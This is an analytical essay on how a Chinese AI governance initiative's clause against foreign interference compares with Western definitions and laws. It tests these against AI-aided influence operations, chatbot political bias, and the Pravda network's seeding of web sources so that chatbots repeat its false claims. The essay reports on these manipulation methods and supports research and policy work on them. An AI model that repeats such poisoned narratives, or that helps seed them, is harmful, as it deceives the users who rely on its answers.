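All the definitions fit this case poorly, because they were written for campaigns and this is an omission. Nobody coerces the buyer's country. The 1981 declaration obliges states to prevent the use of multinational companies as "instruments of political pressure", which applies only if the home government is using the product that way. Under the English wording of the clause, much depends on purpose, and the company's purpose may just be to obey the law at home. The same difficulty arises with FIMI, which requires intentional manipulation, and with foreign malign influence, which requires a hostile effort to influence Americans.

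The criminal offences come a little closer to covering filtered answers because recklessness can be enough. A British prosecutor could argue that a filtered answer misleads the user and interferes with a right to receive information. But the prosecutor would have to prove that someone knew the answer was misleading or intended it to be, and that the company's conduct had the required link to a foreign power. An Australian prosecutor might argue that an undisclosed filter is covert, but would need to show that a foreign principal was involved and that the company was reckless about influencing Australian politics. A duty to tell customers about the filter would protect them better than any of these laws.

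### Does the clause protect governments or the public?

Critics of Chinese texts on information security have long objected that vague wording helps governments silence people. The same objection can be made to the interference clause.

1. The clause does not define interference or manipulation, and it requires no coercion, secrecy or falsehood.
2. There is no forum to judge complaints, so the government that complains decides what counts.
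3. Governments can accuse open critics more easily than hidden deceivers, and some already treat criticism of their political system as interference.
4. The clause has no protection for speech, and it does not cover a government that deceives its own people.
5. It therefore protects governments from criticism more than it protects the public from deception.

The point about definitions holds. As a defender could reply, the clause does give the public some attention by naming disinformation, but naming one clear wrong does not narrow the vague ones listed with it.

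A complaining government can decide what to call interference, but the Initiative's clause gives it no new power, only a respectable way to describe a decision it could have made anyway.

The claim about open critics is plausible because a signed broadcast identifies who is responsible, while investigators may need months to trace a fake network. China's 2016 strategy also supports the claim that some governments regard attacks on their political system as interference. But the claim about open critics is a prediction about how governments will use the clause, and the Chinese bodies that have repeated the clause so far have not used it against particular critics.

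The clause has no safeguard for speech, although another of the Initiative's proposals calls for respect for "the relevant international laws", which include treaties that protect expression. The clause also does not cover governments that deceive their own citizens, but any term for *foreign* interference will have that gap. Hall notes that Britain's offence does not cover purely domestic disinformation either.

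The premises show that a government could use the clause mainly against critics and that the public would have little to counter such use with, but they don't show that this is the clause's main effect.

Defenders of the clause also have a fair complaint about Western terms. FIMI covers mostly legal conduct, and the potential to harm "values" is enough to qualify. People can be imprisoned under British and Australian law, but not under the clause. Britain has also made foreign interference a priority offence under its Online Safety Act, so platforms have duties to keep such content from users. Hall worries that newspapers and think tanks will "trim their conduct" out of fear. He is unconvinced by the government's argument that free speech protections either do not apply to journalism linked to a foreign power or always give way to national security.

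This reply shows that Western laws can be vague too, but it does less to defend the clause itself, because the Western criminal laws have limits that the clause lacks. Prosecutors in both countries need the Attorney General's consent and must prove each element of the offence in court. Official reviewers also publish criticisms of the laws. INSLM's *Espionage, Foreign Interference and Related Offences* (2026) finds most of Australia's offences necessary but some parts too broad, and recommends repealing several. These checks are imperfect, and Hall warns that investigation and arrest can do harm even if no trial follows.

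The complaint that American law names chosen adversaries is also accurate. A definition that covers Beijing's open broadcasts to Americans but not an unlisted government's secret ones is a poor basis for a general rule. Its defenders can answer that an intelligence centre has to set priorities and that the definition carries no penalties. That is a good answer if officials use the definition only to direct analysts, but not if they present it to other countries as a neutral account of interference. The Initiative's clause is fairer on this point because it applies to every state.

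Britain's offence avoids the problem because it applies to friendly and hostile states alike. Parliament has since added a more selective measure, the *National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026* (2026), which became law on 8 July 2026. According to the government's factsheet, it lets the Home Secretary designate particular bodies engaged in state threat activity and creates new offences for people who support them.

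## Known operations and what each definition makes of them

Most of the AI-aided influence operations that investigators have linked to China reached very few people. They generally fit the Initiative's interference clause and the EU's definition of foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI). None of them clearly coerced a state, so they probably did not break the rule of non-intervention. An American campaign from before ChatGPT arguably came closer to breaking it.

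### What AI adds to an influence operation

Jia Zifang and Wang Dong expect generative AI to make cognitive warfare cheaper and more effective. They compare propaganda to a biological population. A professional needs hours or days to make a good article or video, so a human team produces too few for natural selection to work. A model can produce thousands of variants. Audiences ignore most of them, but the few they share survive. Jia and Wang also expect false material to enter the web pages that AI tools learn from or search, so that chatbots later repeat it to people who never saw the original.

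Researchers had the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 write ten false news items about signs of alien life, with invented data and institutions. This shows that a model can produce such items, but not that anyone would believe them or that the most convincing ones would spread.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studies DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. Its operators at first copied articles from other sites almost word for word. On 20 September 2023 they began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles. The researchers could date the change because some of the model's notes to its users had slipped into the published text. They compared the site's output before and after the change, using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

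The site's daily output rose to about 2.4 times its earlier level. It also drew on a wider range of sources, because the model could give a neutral article the slant its operators wanted. A measure of topic diversity rose from 0.29 to 0.45, though it reflects the mix of topics within each article more than the range across the site.

The researchers then showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the change and ten after. Both sets made readers agree more with the articles' arguments. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

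AI let the operators publish more articles without an obvious loss of quality, though the researchers can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time. The rewritten articles seem to have served mainly as cover. The site's real purpose was to spread a smaller number of carefully invented stories. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated one about Ukraine's president buying yachts.

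OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to a Russian network who generated seven tweets from one prompt. Six accounts posted one each. The most viewed tweet got more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 and came from an account with 827. Six tweets are a small sample, but they suggest that an account's audience affects how widely a post spreads more than its wording does, which is a difficulty for Jia and Wang's evolutionary explanation.

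### Operations linked to China

In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister and had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI linked the user to Chinese law enforcement and banned the account.

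OpenAI's investigators found the campaign's hashtag on several platforms, but almost nobody had seen the posts. The most popular meme they found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views, and no YouTube video had more than four. They may have missed some posts, since the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. It is also unclear how much the campaign relied on AI. One Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated. The user also claimed that teams in the same province had experimented with Chinese models, but OpenAI could not confirm this.

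Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she was not familiar with the matter and saw no basis for the accusation, The Edge Singapore reported. Adnkronos' *OpenAI Reports Chinese Official Tried to Attack Takaichi* (2026) reports that she rejected the allegations as groundless at a Friday press conference.

The same user described harsher treatment of Chinese dissidents. In one case, operators supposedly posed as American immigration officials and warned a dissident apparently living in the United States that their public statements had broken the law. If this happened, the operators coerced a person, but not a state. If Chinese officers did it on American soil, they probably broke a separate rule of international law, which forbids a state to exercise police powers in another state's territory without consent.

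Two further campaigns dealt with American technology policy. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) attributes one to accounts probably run by a private Chinese company for provincial governments. The operators posed as Americans and blamed AI data centres for higher electricity bills. The other campaign produced comments and cartoons attacking US tariffs. The people behind it used terms typical of China's police, but OpenAI could not establish who employed them. OpenAI gave the activity the lowest rating on a six-point impact scale because it stayed on one platform and did not spread beyond the operation's own accounts.

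OpenAI has an interest in this story because it needs data centres and benefits if people associate opposition to them with China. But it acknowledges that the debate is legitimate and that the campaign does not seem to have changed public opinion. The operators posted their comments next to links to genuine news reports about electricity prices, so a reader could have learned something true about prices and been deceived only about who was speaking. FIMI and the American definition of foreign malign influence can both cover this, since neither requires falsehood.

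### The GoLaxy documents

GoLaxy is a Beijing company that grew out of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Goldstein and Benson of Vanderbilt University published a leaked archive of its files in *The GoLaxy Documents*. Vanderbilt University (2025) puts the archive at nearly 400 pages. In files reviewed for The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025), the company describes identifying some 180,000 Twitter accounts in Hong Kong and spreading messages that played down opposition to the 2020 national security law. Before Taiwan's January 2024 election, it recommended messages that exploited divisions among voters. Taipei Times (2026) reports that the documents also describe a database of Taiwanese political figures, including President William Lai.

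GoLaxy also claims to have profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress. Former American officials told The New York Times that they had seen no evidence of a GoLaxy campaign in the United States. The company denied building a bot network or doing any work related to Hong Kong or elections. After the newspaper contacted it, it began removing references to its national security work from its website.

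Accounts of the documents differ on how far GoLaxy used AI. In an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), the Vanderbilt researchers wrote that the company was "already undertaking" a new kind of AI-driven operation. The New York Times could not tell from the documents whether GoLaxy had used its system to generate and distribute propaganda automatically. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) links the campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan to fake personas made with tools including DeepSeek's reasoning model. But DeepSeek released that model in January 2025, too late to have been used in either campaign.

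*Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg 2026), an analysis of Chinese firms that monitor and steer online opinion, gives a more modest picture of GoLaxy. It reports that the fake accounts in the company's files were at an early stage of development, and that the company struggled to create Facebook personas and was short of money. Other operators did use AI in Taiwan's election. ASPI's *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests* (2024) describes several Chinese attempts to sway voters and concludes that they probably had minimal impact on the result.

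Taiwan is also a difficult case for the interference clause. Beijing considers the island part of China, so it would not accept that a campaign there interferes in another country's affairs. The English text might still cover the campaign, because it can be read as opposing the manipulation of opinion anywhere. If the Chinese text treats manipulation only as a means of interfering abroad, Beijing could say that the clause does not apply. Other governments also recognise Hong Kong as part of China, so none of the definitions of foreign interference fits a Chinese campaign aimed at residents there.

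### American campaigns and Chinese accusations

In March 2024 Reuters reported that President Trump had authorised the CIA in 2019 to run a covert campaign on Chinese social media, in which operatives used false identities to spread unfavourable stories about China's government. The CIA declined to comment. That June, Reuters reported that the US military had used fake accounts in 2020 and 2021 to turn Filipinos against China's Sinovac vaccine. It identified at least 300 such accounts on X. A senior US defence official acknowledged that the military had secretly disparaged the vaccine in developing countries.

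Generative AI was not yet in wide use, so the interference clause would not cover these campaigns unless the operators used some other form of AI. But the vaccine campaign resembles the pandemic example New Zealand gives of a possible breach of non-intervention. A court might find no coercion, since the Philippine government could still buy the vaccine and Filipinos could still take it.

Jia and Wang accuse the United States and its allies of waging cognitive warfare against China with lies about forced labour and vaccine quality. One of their examples is a 2023 statement by Carlos Del Toro, then US Navy Secretary, that China used slave labour to build warships. Del Toro said this openly, and Jia and Wang do not suggest that AI was involved. They mostly predict what AI will do, warning that it will let Western countries produce thousands of similar claims.

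Their example supports one of the critics' worries about the clause. If an official's signed statement counts as cognitive warfare, a human rights report could too. People can settle whether Del Toro was right by looking at the evidence about Chinese shipyards, without needing a definition of interference.

### Exported chatbots

A Chinese chatbot can repeat its government's claims to foreigners without anyone running a campaign. NIST (2025), the US government's standards agency, found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives as American models did. The comparison used three OpenAI models and one from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). The results cover only Chinese narratives, so they don't show whether the American models are equally inclined to repeat Washington's.

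NIST later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi repeated about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but 7% in English. Developers who wanted to sway foreigners would probably have put at least as much effort into English. The gap fits better with a company complying with censorship at home, although Chinese speakers abroad still get the more political answers.

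Fortune (2025) describes an independent audit in which NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested DeepSeek with ten false narratives. In three cases, DeepSeek gave the Chinese government's position even though the question had nothing to do with China. This is harder to explain as mere avoidance of forbidden subjects, but ten narratives are too few to show how often it happens.

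The bias does not always persist when other developers build on a Chinese model. In *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, Albergotti (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model told researchers there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a model trained on its outputs acknowledged evidence of "internment-type facilities".

American chatbots can also repeat a foreign state's message. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found material from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, tested ten leading AI tools, which repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The network's operators may be responsible for FIMI, but the companies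 behind the chatbots presumably did not intend to help Moscow.

There is less evidence about bias towards Washington. Jia and Wang cite an experiment in which Chinese researchers gave ChatGPT descriptions of 173 American foreign policy actions from 1950 to 2024, including sanctions, vetoes and military interventions, and asked it to summarise each action and its motives. They then compared the emotional tone of the answers with that of the descriptions. ChatGPT made American actions look more legitimate and America's opponents look worse. However, ChatGPT may repeat a government's own justification when asked for its motives. The same test on Chinese and Russian actions would show whether it favours Washington in particular or any government whose motives it explains.

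The table summarises how the main definitions apply. It leaves out the British and Australian offences, which concern harm to those countries' own interests or politics.

| Case | Unlawful intervention? | Interference clause? | FIMI? | Foreign malign influence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC Weekly | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Campaign against Takaichi | Probably not | Yes, if it used AI | Yes | No, the target was Japan |
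| Posts about US data centres | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a Chinese government body was behind them |
| GoLaxy's work on Taiwan | Probably not | Disputed, given Beijing's position on Taiwan | Yes, if the documents are accurate | No, the target was Taiwan |
| US vaccine campaign | Possibly | Not unless it used AI | Yes | No, the US was the source |
| Biased answers from Chinese chatbots | Probably not | Depends on purpose | Only if intentional and coordinated | Only if part of a hostile state effort |

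### Does China break its own clause?

Critics can accuse China of hypocrisy because it opposes using AI to manipulate opinion and interfere abroad, while people working for Chinese state bodies appear to do both. This would not be a breach of law, since the Initiative is not binding.

Much of the evidence comes from people with a reason to exaggerate. The user in the Takaichi case was writing progress reports, and GoLaxy's files include claims about what its products could do. GBH (2025) reports that other Chinese operators used ChatGPT to write marketing material and performance reviews for their bosses. These documents are better evidence of what the operators wanted to do than of what they achieved. The evidence in the Takaichi case is stronger because investigators found posts with the same rare hashtag, from accounts created at about the right time.

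State direction is harder to prove. Defense One (2025) notes that there is no public confirmation that the government directly controls GoLaxy, and the company calls itself a "purely independent commercial enterprise". Current and former American officials told The New York Times that Beijing endorses GoLaxy's information operations and that the party ultimately controls the company, even if the government does not direct its daily work. According to Ohlberg, thousands of Chinese government offices buy services to monitor and steer opinion, and even small cities with little foreign contact want to control fake accounts on Western platforms. A campaign abroad could therefore begin with a local official's purchase rather than an order from Beijing.

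In international law, a provincial police force is part of the state, so China would be responsible for its campaign even if the central government knew nothing about it. To hold China responsible for a private company's campaign, a victim would generally have to show that the state instructed, directed or controlled that campaign. General ties to the state are not enough. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice declined to hold the United States responsible for the contras' own abuses, although it had armed and financed them. But China can be hypocritical without being legally responsible, if it tolerates a trade in fake accounts while opposing manipulation at the UN.

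Mao's denial is weak evidence by itself, because a government would probably deny the accusation whether or not it was true. Beijing could better defend itself by arguing that Takaichi interfered first when she criticised its policies in Inner Mongolia. The user's reports presented these operations as countering hostile influence. But the clause has no exception for retaliation, and the planned campaign went well beyond answering her. It included fake complaints from foreign residents about immigration, which is plainly Japan's own affair.

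The reply that the United States has also run covert campaigns is accurate. It weakens Washington's standing to complain, but it doesn't make China's conduct consistent with the clause. It also doesn't apply to Japan, which had no part in the American campaigns. The evidence supports a charge of hypocrisy against some Chinese state bodies and their contractors, but it doesn't show that China's leaders ordered the campaigns.

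The New York Times reported in August 2025 that the Trump administration had dismantled the teams at the State Department, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that warned the public about foreign influence campaigns. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he closed his department's office to protect Americans' free speech. American spy agencies still collected information on foreign manipulation, but the public now depends more for such warnings on companies such as OpenAI, which see only part of an operation and sometimes have a stake in the subject.

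### Cooperation without a shared definition

Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher who wants Beijing and Washington to treat disinformation as a shared problem, points out that someone can make a convincing fake video in minutes, while a proper forensic examination can take days or weeks. By then, one government may already have blamed the other. Dong compares this to the Cuban missile crisis, when the Americans needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode a crucial letter from Khrushchev. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, which gave leaders time to check before reacting, though it settled none of their disputes.

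Dong proposes adding a similar arrangement to existing US-China crisis channels, so that officials have a few hours to consult each other about a major incident involving AI-generated material. Suppose a video appears to show a Chinese ship ramming an American one. The two sides could consult without agreeing on what interference means, as long as they agreed that the video might be fake and that a mistake would be dangerous. But if the video is genuine, the guilty side could use those hours to prepare a denial. Dong also accepts that a leader can hardly ask an angry public to wait for the results of an investigation.

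Dong also suggests making content labels readable across borders, so that each country can tell where an AI-generated video came from and whether someone has altered it. This needs agreement on technical standards, but again not on interference. Like the detectors that TC260 called for, labels would not necessarily show who ordered a video, and operators who run open models on their own computers could leave the labels out.

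Dong also proposes that both countries publish more official records and other primary sources in a form that AI systems can easily read. Dong thinks future influence campaigns may target mainly machines rather than people, and better sources would give chatbots something reliable to cite. Each government could do this without the other's agreement. But when a chatbot is asked about Xinjiang and the Chinese government's records contradict the testimony of former detainees, its developers would have to decide how far to trust each source. If they sided with the detainees, Beijing could call that decision interference.
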